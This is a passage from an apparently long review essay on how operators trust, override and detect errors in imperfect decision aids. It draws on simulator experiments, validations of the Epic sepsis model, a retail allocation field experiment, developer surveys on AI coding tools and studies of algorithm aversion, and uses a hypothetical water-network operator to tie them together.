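People may also adjust to each kind of error separately. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that participants who got feedback after each trial adjusted how they responded to alarms based on how often alarms were true, and how they responded to silence based on how often silence was right. This is closer to Meyer's principle than to the pattern in the other experiments. In a meta-analysis, Schuler also found that cross-checking was, if anything, more sensitive to misses than to false alarms, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

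Frequent false alarms will probably slow Joan's response to real leaks, and may also keep her watching gauges that the alarm was supposed to monitor for her. Because leaks are rare, she will probably get many false alarms.

### The point at which an aid stops helping

Operators can detect fewer failures with an unreliable aid than with none. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for system failures. At low workload, every group detected every failure. When failures occurred while pilots were inspecting a target, those with no aid detected 92%. Pilots whose aid was 60% reliable detected 58% if it was prone to misses and 42% if it was prone to false alarms. After an alert, the false-alarm group took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared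 with about four seconds in the other groups with an aid.

The data are limited, with only ten failures per pilot, but the aid apparently did more than waste the pilots' time. Some busy pilots probably relied on it to monitor the gauges and then did not act on its alerts.

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 16 studies to estimate how reliable such an aid has to be to improve performance. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains their method. The studies provided 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with the same information but no aid. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. A few scored +2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability and the differences between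 them were also significant. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

This scoring ignores how large each effect was. A small effect in a large study scores 1, and a large effect in a small study may score 0. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes from 12 studies and obtained

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

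where d is the improvement with the aid in standard deviations. The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in effects. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group on very similar tasks, and without those two there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

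Joan's assistant would fall below both estimates at 60% accuracy and above both at 90%. But most of these studies used detection tasks, where random guessing is often right half the time. If Joan has six possible actions to choose from, an assistant that picks the right one 60% of the time does much better than chance. How well the operator performs without the aid should also matter.

A tool's measured reliability also depends on which cases count. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. Its reliability exceeded 65% only if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored. A supplier of leak alarms could similarly raise its reliability figure by counting every quiet hour as a success.

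Wickens and Colcombe, who put the threshold at about 75% reliability, cite research suggesting that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it, even though they would do better to ignore the aid. This is a problem for both claims about Joan. A poor assistant may not drive her away, and if she keeps using it on a busy night, requiring her approval may stop fewer of its errors than her low opinion of it would suggest.

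### Noticing that an aid has got worse

Joan also needs to notice when the assistant's accuracy changes. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how much worse an aid has to become before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or fell, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

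The table shows the estimated fall in accuracy that would give an even chance of a report by each point.

| Trials so far | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, because no aid lost more than 10 points. By the end, the aid that had started out better had to decline further before people reported it. Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability leads people to attribute the first errors to chance.

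However, people who had used the 75% aid seemed more sensitive to declines partly because they were readier to suspect the aid. In the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in that aid within 100 trials even if there had been none, compared with about 9% for the better aid. After a bad first month, Joan might likewise report a decline that hasn't happened.

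A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors. Participants had a roughly even chance of reporting this fall after 40 trials, which Joan would reach in about 12 days at 100 recommendations a month. She would probably need longer to notice it, because the participants were checking every answer and looking for this kind of change. The experiment did not test whether people notice an unannounced improvement, as Joan has to in her second month.

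### Students, professionals and real stakes

Few of the people in these simulators were experienced professionals. Raeth and Reising describe Lee and Moray's participants as inexperienced, and the drone pilots were students. Unlike most people in online experiments, they had practised their tasks, but they lacked years of job experience and had no professional reputation to protect.

The limited evidence on professionals fits the reliability threshold fairly well. Rein and colleagues include a 2010 study of certified air traffic controllers, in which a 67% reliable aid made almost no difference to performance and a 75% reliable aid improved it moderately.

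Experience might also change how trust recovers. Raeth and Reising assumed that experienced pilots judge automation by a longer stretch of its history, and simulated a flight with seven failures. The simulated experienced pilot lost less trust after each failure, but took 17 minutes longer than the inexperienced one to return to 90% trust. This difference follows from their assumption and is not a finding about real pilots. If the assumption is right, Joan's experience would keep her from overreacting to one bad recommendation, but she would take longer to regain trust after a bad month.

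Simulators are most useful for showing what happens when an operator has other work to do. The drone pilots detected every failure at low workload, even with a poor aid, and the harm appeared only when they were busy. An online experiment with a single task could easily miss this harm.

However, mistakes in a simulator cause no real damage, such as a flooded street. Failures are also far more common there than in most real systems, so participants get much more practice at handling them. Riley's experiments, which Raeth and Reising used to add danger to their model, suggest that people rely less on automation when it has already proved unreliable and its errors would be more serious. In one experiment, danger affected trust only after the second failure. Joan might therefore forgive one wrong recommendation to close a major valve, but after a second wrong recommendation she might avoid the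 assistant for longer than the pasteurisation experiments would predict.

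## How users treat inaccurate assistants in deployment

Clinicians, retail planners and software developers use imperfect recommendations in their daily work, where mistakes have real consequences. Their behaviour is harder to interpret than that of people in a simulator, because researchers have often measured either the accuracy of the recommendations or how people responded to them, but not both. Studies of a common hospital alert measured its accuracy, for example, while surveys of developers asked about trust and use.

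### A hospital alert that improved

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

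*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that the model would score a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

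Epic had reported much better performance and disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A supplier and a hospital can therefore disagree in good faith about the same tool's accuracy.

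The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first version found areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Whether a nurse had good reason to distrust the model could therefore depend on the hospital.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is a different type of model, which Epic trains on each hospital's own data and on a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems.

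| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row uses the threshold at which each version catches 60% of sepsis cases. The second version did better at every site, but about three quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not develop sepsis. At the University of Michigan, where that share was highest, 1,000 visits would produce alerts for about 190 patients, of whom about 25 would develop sepsis. The model would miss another 16 patients who developed it.

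True alerts often came early enough to be useful. Depending on the site, the median true alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

The change of version closely resembles Joan's situation. All four health systems had sent clinicians alerts from the first version, then switched to the better one without changing the rest of the workflow. Clinicians who had learned to ignore the alerts now had a reason to look at them again. But Wong and colleagues measured how well the models predicted sepsis, not whether clinicians noticed the improvement or acted on more of the alerts.

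A poor tool can also stay in use for years, whatever its users think of it. Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second. Managers usually choose such a system, and a clinician who doubts it can ignore its alerts but can't replace it. The number of hospitals with an alert is therefore poor evidence that clinicians trust it.

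Clinicians' responses to alerts can affect the accuracy that researchers measure. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened. If staff dismissed a true alert and never treated the patient, the study would count it as a false alarm. If an alert prompted them to treat someone who didn't have an infection, the study might count it as a success. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch.

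### When an override is correct

Clinicians override an alert when they close it without doing what it recommends. Where 87% of flagged patients never develop sepsis, most overrides will be correct even if the clinician barely looks at the patient, so a high override rate is not necessarily a sign of stubborn distrust.

For the same reason, the share of overrides that were correct is a poor measure of how well clinicians use an alert. The table compares two invented clinicians who each receive the 190 Michigan alerts.

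| | Dismisses every alert | Checks each patient |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 0 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| False alerts acted on | 0 of 165 | 60 of 165 |
| Overrides | 190 | 110 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 87% | 95% |

The first clinician gets no benefit from the alert and the second gets most of it, but an audit of their overrides would show only a small difference. The share of true alerts that each one overrode is more useful, at 100% for the first and 20% for the second. To calculate it, auditors need to know which flagged patients had sepsis.

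Clinicians sometimes override alerts for reasons other than distrust. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a clinician had already suspected an infection and started treatment. The clinician might then close the alert because she agreed with it and had nothing more to do.

Repeated alerts also raise the override rate. If every score above the threshold produced an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. A clinician who closes the fifth alert about a patient she has just examined may still trust the model. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those remaining would still be false. The override rate could therefore fall after such a change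 even if trust did not increase.

Still, so many false alarms may do harm. In the simulator experiments, false alarms slowed people's responses even to true alerts, and staff on a hospital ward have plenty of other work to turn to.

### Shop planners who overruled a model they understood

People also overrule tools for reasons other than errors. In a field experiment at the fashion group Tapestry, allocators overruled a simple algorithm more often than an opaque one, even though the two performed about equally well. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment and also draws on 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions.

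Allocators decided how many products to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they saw a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they saw one from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and data such as promotions and holidays. Both types of recommendation often differed from the allocators' initial judgments.

When a recommendation from the simple algorithm surprised them, allocators tried to work out how it had arrived at the number. They often came up with a story linking the inputs to the output, decided the algorithm was wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that the overruling led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue when the two models performed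 similarly.

On average, allocators would have done better to follow the simple algorithm more often, but some of their decisions to overrule it may have been right. The algorithm averaged the last three weeks' sales, so an allocator who sent extra stock for a holiday the following week would have been using information that the algorithm lacked.

The experiment also can't show that allocators rejected the simple model because they could inspect it, since they knew that colleagues had worked on the opaque one. DeStefano et al. attribute the opaque model's higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and allocators' inability to question the model. To separate these factors, a company would have to test an opaque model that colleagues had not worked on, or a simple one that they had.

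Accepting a recommendation because one can't find fault with it is a weak form of trust. It worked well at Tapestry because the opaque model was good enough. If that model had been wrong as often as Joan's assistant was in its first month, the allocators might have accepted many of its wrong recommendations.

Neither model started badly and then improved, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about lasting distrust, but it suggests one way distrust could last. Suppose Joan learns in the first month that the assistant confuses faulty sensors with leaks. She can then attribute any surprising leak warning to a faulty sensor, and she may keep doing so after engineers have fixed the assistant. Telling her exactly what they changed could help, and so could having operators she respects test the repaired version.

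### Developers who distrust AI and use it anyway

Software developers have used AI assistants heavily enough that surveys can track both trust and use. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow runs the best-known of these surveys. The table combines results from its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *A look back before we look forward* (2026) with the previous year's figures from Tech Brew (2025) and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

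| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| Trusted the accuracy of their output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrusted it | 31% | 46% |
| Had a favourable view of using them | Over 70% | 60% |

Use of AI tools rose by 17 percentage points while trust in them fell by 10. More than half of the people who distrusted the tools in 2025 were using them. That year, 46% of respondents distrusted the output, and only 21.5% did not use AI tools. Even if all the non-users distrusted the output, about 24% of respondents distrusted it and still used the tools.

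For most of these developers, distrust seems to mean more checking. In 2025, 66% said they were frustrated by AI answers that are almost right, and 45% by the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code. A 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by the programming-tools company JetBrains, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家, found that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. In the same survey, 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

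Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, which collected 30,903 responses, also suggests that trust depends on being able to check the AI's output. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions.

Among developers in the 2025 survey who ruled out using AI for at least one task, 76% ruled it out for deploying and monitoring software, 59% for committing and reviewing code, and 29% for writing code. Deployment and monitoring are the closest of these to Joan's work, because a mistake there can affect a system that people are already using. Distrust may lead developers to check AI's work when checking is easy and to avoid using AI when errors could do serious harm. But they might also have avoided it for deployment because they had fewer suitable tools or because their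 employers didn't allow them.

Distrust may lead even current users to use AI tools a little less. In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) reported in March, 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. But less frequent use may instead explain the distrust, because it gives people less chance to learn when the tools work.

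### What the surveys leave open

Different volunteers answer the surveys each year, so the results don't show that any particular developer lost trust. As use spread, the new users may have been more sceptical than the earlier ones. Developers might also have given the tools harder tasks as the tools improved, and so have seen just as many errors.

They also don't show whether use kept rising in 2026. In that year's survey, 17.2% of developers said they didn't use AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. That is lower than the earlier 21.5%, but the question had changed. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the earlier surveys asked whether people used AI in their development process, while the 2026 survey asked which kinds of AI tools or agents they used in their role at work.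 Stack Overflow also recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so its respondents may not be typical of developers in general.

The surveys did not measure the tools' error rates, so it is also hard to tell how much of the distrust is warranted. Controlled trials have had mixed results on whether the tools help. Libnanews describes an analysis of three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed company, in which developers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks a week. The research organisation METR found the opposite in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced developers working on large projects they had known for an average of five years.

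A tool could easily help one developer and slow down another if they differ in how well they work without it. Opinions in the JetBrains survey fit this explanation. Of developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Similarly, Joan, who knows her network well, may gain less from an assistant than a new colleague would.

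Distrust also doesn't guarantee that people check. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. According to the Japanese news site @IT (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. So at least 48% sometimes committed AI-generated code without checking it, even though they didn't fully trust it. Sonar has a commercial interest in this finding, and a developer might reasonably skip the check on a throwaway prototype. But 58% of the developers who had tried AI also used it on services their organisations considered critical.

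In TechRadar's account of the 2026 survey, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, calls developers' scepticism a critical safeguard now that AI agents work more independently. The Sonar results suggest that this safeguard is inconsistent, because developers who doubt the code may still commit it when they are short of time.

Developers can often run code on a test system and throw it away if it fails, so a tool that is wrong a third of the time may still be worth using. An operator like Joan can't test a valve closure on a spare copy of the network. If checking a recommendation takes her nearly as long as working out the answer herself, she has a stronger reason to stop using an assistant she distrusts.

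### The evidence a control room could provide

Control rooms and the centres where staff watch computer networks for faults and attacks are the workplaces closest to Joan's case. The most useful evidence from them for the first claim would track both an assistant's accuracy and the same operators' reliance on it as the assistant improved from a bad start. The sepsis validations, the Tapestry experiment and the developer surveys don't do this.

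Libnanews reports that in August 2026 Uber attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to AI agents, which also analyse alerts and fix bugs. This shows that Uber uses its agents heavily, but not how often they were right or whether engineers had once avoided them.

Approval rates can mislead even when a company also records accuracy. Suppose that in the first month, Joan approves 80% of the assistant's right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones. The table shows two possible second months, each with 100 recommendations.

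| | First month | Second month, same habits | Second month, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 48 of 60 | 72 of 90 | 57 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 12 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total approved | 60 | 75 | 60 |

If Joan treats right and wrong recommendations as before, her approvals rise from 60 to 75 because more of the recommendations are right. A manager might wrongly conclude that she had regained trust. If her approvals stay at 60, the manager might conclude that nothing had changed, although she now approves 63% of the right recommendations, down from 80%. To avoid these mistakes, the company would have to count right and wrong recommendations separately, including a sample of those she rejected.

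A water company would also need to know whether the assistant had improved or the second month's problems were just easier. The four health systems in the sepsis study kept calculating the old model's scores in the background after the switch, so that Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients. The company could likewise keep running the unrepaired version of its assistant in the background.

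The company could test whether the bad month caused any remaining avoidance by giving the assistant to a random half of its operators at the start and to the rest only after the repair. In the second month, both groups would use the same assistant, now 90% accurate. If the first group approved fewer of the assistant's correct recommendations, the likely reason would be what they saw in the first month, although they would also have had an extra month of practice. Following both groups for a year would show how long the difference lasted.

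Researchers could make a rougher version of this comparison with the systems hospitals already have. Clinicians at all four sites in the 2026 validation had used Epic's first model before they received the second. Researchers could compare how often these clinicians act on true alerts with how often clinicians do so at otherwise similar hospitals that started with the second model.

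## Experiments on whether control over the output restores use

Giving operators more control over an assistant might win them back after a bad first month. Dietvorst and colleagues, who had found in 2015 that people avoid a model after seeing it err, tested a version of this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They let some participants change a model's forecasts and compared how many chose to use it with and without that option.

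### Choosing a model that one can adjust

In Study 1, 288 people at a university laboratory predicted the percentiles of 20 real high school students on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They read that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and that accurate forecasts could earn them up to $5.

Most participants then chose between using the model for all 20 students and making their own forecasts without seeing the model's. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. Others could move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third group could replace 10 of the 20 with any number.

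The table covers the first three of the four studies in the working paper version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the journal article, the working paper's Studies 3 and 4 became Studies 2 and 3.

| Study and task | Chose a model they couldn't change | Chose a model with a limit on each adjustment | Chose a model they could overrule on 10 of 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (10 percentiles) | 73% |
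| 2: airline passengers by state, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3: test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (10 percentiles), 71% (5), 68% (2) | No such group |

People were much more willing to use the model when they had some control over its forecasts, but the amount of control hardly mattered. In Study 3, the differences between the three limits on adjustments were not statistically significant, even though one limit allowed changes of only 2 percentiles and the model's average error was 17.5. Moving every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error only to 15.5.

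Participants who chose the model also adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles when the limits were 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found a similar effect with a different task. Their 280 online participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and could choose to use a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

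Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how each factor affected the model's forecasts. The charts made little difference to how many participants chose the model (64% with them, 60% without). They estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw, so the charts may have helped slightly.

### Choices after learning about errors

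In the first three studies, participants knew the model's average error but chose a forecasting method before using the model. An operator like Joan has already experienced the assistant's mistakes. In Study 4, which came closer to her situation, 818 online participants made ten forecasts, learned how far off those forecasts had been on average, and then chose a method for ten more.

In the first round, half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged. The rest could adjust them, some by up to 10 percentiles and others by any amount. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, and limiting the adjustments made no significant difference to their satisfaction.

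After participants learned their average error, satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among those who had used the model unchanged. The working paper presents this as evidence that control makes people more tolerant of errors. The accepted text of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* omits these ratings because participants had learned about two other methods before giving the second set. The evidence on tolerance is weak, since participants who had used the model unchanged might have rated it lower simply because they now knew they could have adjusted it.

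In every group, more than 80% of participants chose to use the model in some form for the second round. Among those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Participants who could adjust the model also thought more highly of it, relative to themselves, than the others did.

Part of this difference may have nothing to do with control. Participants who had used the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not found out how hard the task was and may therefore have overestimated their own ability.

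Unlike participants in the 2015 studies, Joan can follow some recommendations and reject others, so she may keep using her assistant more than those studies suggest. But she also sees individual mistakes, while participants in Study 4 learned only their average error, so the mistakes may discourage her more.

### Why a little control might be enough

Dietvorst and colleagues offer two explanations. In the working paper, they suggest that people think algorithms are better than humans on average but too rigid, and want to be able to step in when an algorithm gets a particular case wrong. In the journal article, they put more weight on people's dislike of errors they can't do anything about.

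Under both explanations, people should want enough room to correct a serious mistake, which a limit of 2 percentiles doesn't give them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. Participants' small adjustments fit this interpretation.

People also seem to want control over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary experiment, participants could use forecasts from either an algorithm or a previous participant. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the person from 21% to 41%. Control may therefore make people more willing to commit to any fallible source, without removing any preference for one over another.

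Some increase in use is also reasonable, because people who can adjust a forecast can either leave it alone or use what they know to improve it. But the share choosing the model rose by 21 percentage points even when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles, which is too little to improve them much.

### Whether the decisions improve

In Studies 1 and 3, participants with some control over the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did. The second round of Study 4 shows that the adjustments themselves contributed little.

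| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |
| Model, with adjustments of any size | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Participants chose their own method, so the groups may also have differed in skill. In the first round, when the researchers assigned methods at random, people who could adjust the forecasts by any amount made significantly larger errors than the model alone.

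In Study 2, participants who could overrule the model on 10 of 20 cases chose it more often than those who couldn't change it (77% compared with 47%), but the two groups were about equally accurate on average. One reason is that people who could overrule the model made large changes. Another is that people who turned down the adjustable model forecast worse on their own than those who turned down the fixed one, with average errors of 9.0 and 7.7 ranks. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that mainly careless forecasters turned down a model they could overrule.

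Joan can reject a recommendation and do something else, which is more like this free overruling than like a small adjustment. She may still do better than these participants, because she sometimes knows things that the assistant doesn't, such as which pump is out of service. Dietvorst and colleagues cite supply-chain research in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts tended to reduce errors, while their small ones did not help.

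*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) is a cleaner test of whether adjustments help. Its 292 online participants chose between an algorithm's recommendation and that of an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to monitor and adjust the recommendation raised this share by 7 percentage points. Since their accuracy was equal, choosing the algorithm more often could not by itself improve the results. Accuracy fell when participants could make adjustments, and they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

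In the bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants outperformed the model, and all but one of those 68 could see its forecasts. But participants who could change the forecasts freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with the model's usual error of about 80. The group that had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or forecast without it did worse, with an average error of 128, because about half of that group forecast without it.

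Whether greater acceptance is good depends on whether the model is more accurate than its user. Suppose that being able to edit recommendations raised the share Joan follows from 32% to 76%, as in Study 1. Suppose also that her edits make no difference on average and that she can't tell good recommendations from bad. She is right 75% of the time on her own.

| Assistant's accuracy | Right decisions per 100 if she follows 32% | Right decisions per 100 if she follows 76% |
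|---|---|---|
| 60% (first month) | 70 | 64 |
| 90% (second month) | 80 | 86 |

The same feature would reduce her right decisions by more than six per hundred in the first month and increase them by as many in the second. A company that wants to use editing to encourage acceptance should therefore wait until the assistant outperforms its operators.

These experiments measured acceptance, attitudes and average accuracy, but not how much harm people prevented by stopping wrong recommendations. Letting people make only small adjustments may make them more willing to use a system while preventing them from correcting its worst mistakes. If Joan could change a recommended pump speed by only 2%, she might feel more involved, but she couldn't stop the assistant from starting the wrong pump.

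### Control over how the model works

A company could instead involve operators in building the assistant. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* distinguishes outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, from process control, the ability to influence how the tool is developed. Joan would have outcome control if she could edit a recommendation, and process control if she could help choose how the assistant detects leaks.

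Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested both kinds of control with online participants. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change which factors it considered did not. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than those who had only one. This resembles Study 3, where people wanted some control but more control added little.

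Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed the earlier finding on outcome control, and they note that it is difficult to reproduce. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites for paid online tasks. The website probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because Dietvorst and colleagues had found the effect on Mechanical Turk and Bohlen and colleagues later found it on Prolific. The effect seems to be real, but its size may depend on the task and on how researchers present the choice to participants.

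### When correcting a system lowers trust

People usually adjust a forecast before they know whether it was wrong, whereas correcting an obvious mistake may make them think worse of the system.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, analysed data from 153 online participants who reviewed 90 images. A simulated face detector had drawn boxes on the images and made errors in 18 of them, such as missing a face or boxing something else. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from this between rounds. The others only marked each result as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

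Participants who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. This was true whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them. Participants may also have resented the extra work.

The experiment also provides some evidence on the timing of errors. People whose system improved noticed the improvement, but by the end they did not trust it significantly more than people whose system got worse trusted theirs. Everyone saw 18 errors in 90 images, so this result is consistent with people judging the system by its whole record. There was no sign that early errors damaged trust more than later ones, although the session took only about 14 minutes.

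The participants who corrected the boxes did more work than the others and also expected the system to learn. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two factors in an experiment with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Whether participants expected the system to learn made no significant difference. Those who corrected the boxes were more likely to think it had got worse.

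According to the paper's abstract, feedback also lowered trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task, but neither effect was statistically significant in the new analysis. Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of their four groups, so their study was not an independent replication. The evidence that correcting errors reduces trust therefore comes mainly from the original experiment.

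Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a more subjective task. A classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and others did this and also chose better words themselves. Neither type of feedback had a significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. In all groups, participants thought the classifier became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80%.

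Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to subjectivity. People who choose better words may feel that they are teaching the system to think as they do, rather than correcting a clear error, as they would when redrawing a box. This could also help explain why control had a positive effect in the forecasting experiments, where participants couldn't see the right answer when they made their adjustments. But photographs and textbook passages differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied subjectivity while keeping the task the same.

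If the explanation is right, the effect on Joan's trust depends on what kind of correction she makes. Replacing a recommended pump that is out of service would remind her that the assistant gets basic facts wrong. Choosing a slightly more cautious pressure setting is a matter of judgement and might harm her trust less. Participants in all of these experiments had to give whatever feedback their group's task required, so the effect could also be smaller if corrections were optional. The experiments did not test whether people who trusted the system less would also use it less.

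### Advice from a system that includes a person

Human control could also affect people who receive advice after someone else has reviewed it. For example, a repair crew might be more willing to follow the assistant's recommendation if they knew Joan had approved it.

*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, an experiment published in *Decision Analysis*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combined the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use the combined systems' advice more. When told how accurate the sources were, participants used advice from all three more, and they used the more accurate sources most.

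Labeling a recommendation as approved by an operator may therefore do little to make a crew follow it. The water company would probably do better to tell the crew how often approved recommendations have been right.

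## Experiments on whether reviewers stop wrong recommendations

A water company has to find out how many wrong recommendations its operators stop before it can tell its crews how reliable the approved ones are. Researchers usually measure this by planting errors in an aid's output and counting how many its users fail to catch. The classic experiment is in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

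### Students and pilots who followed wrong prompts

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, describes the task. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

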